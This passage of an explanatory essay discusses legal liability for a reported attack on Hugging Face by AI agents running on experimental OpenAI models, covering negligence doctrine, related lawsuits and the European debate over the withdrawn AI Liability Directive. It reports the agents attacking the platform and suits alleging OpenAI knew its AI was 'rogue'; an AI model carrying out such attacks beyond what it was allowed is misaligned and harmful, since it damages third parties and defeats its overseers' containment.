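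A spokesman for OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. A problem that every lab has may be very hard to solve, which favours leniency. But if every lab has identified it, OpenAI can hardly say that it was unforeseeable.

Learned Hand considered a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their barges in a storm that their crews could have avoided if they had received weather reports by radio. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Other labs' practices are therefore useful evidence of what is possible, but they do not settle what OpenAI should have done.

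The court may also have to decide how specific OpenAI's foresight had to be. The company knew that its models could carry out cyberattacks, but it could argue that it had no reason to expect these agents to attack this platform. The state could dispute that this matters, since the man on the roof did not know whom his bricks would hit, and a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses has to contain them without knowing who would catch them. OpenAI could argue more persuasively that companies must test dangerous abilities to learn about them, but this justifies the tests, not weak containment. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

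Other plaintiffs also rely on what OpenAI knew. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes a suit by a public interest law nonprofit over the same attack. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announces a suit alleging that OpenAI knowingly released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings.

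### The European dispute over liability rules

European lawmakers disagree about whether victims should have to prove that a company knew about a flaw. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have kept the requirement to prove fault but made the proof easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI's output.

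The European Parliament argued about the withdrawal on 22 October 2026, during a debate on global rules for AI. The Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called it "a big mistake", according to Stanciuc. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it dangerous junk and hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a new liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the EU's AI Act is already a full rulebook, and accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a different planet.

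Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal of the directive. He said that the Commission had supported the directive, but national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that the AI Act and the new product liability directive already cover some of the same issues.

Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, thinks this leaves victims with too little. Fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating anyone, and people still struggle to prove fault and causation. Van Sparrentak's comparison to a phone charger is a weaker argument for new rules, because the product liability directive already treats software like a charger, regardless of what the company knew.

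The attack on Hugging Face is a better example of what the existing rules don't cover. Hugging Face could not claim under the product liability directive because it is a company. The agents were also running on experimental models that OpenAI had not put on the market. A European company in the same position would probably have to prove fault under national law, using records that the AI company holds. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy nonprofit, says in Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of parliament have drawn attention to this lack of protection.

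The dispute does not divide neatly by party. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed international inspections, mandatory testing before release and liability requirements in the same debate. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The old directive's disclosure rules would have mattered most for known flaws, because a company's test results are often the only proof that it knew about them.
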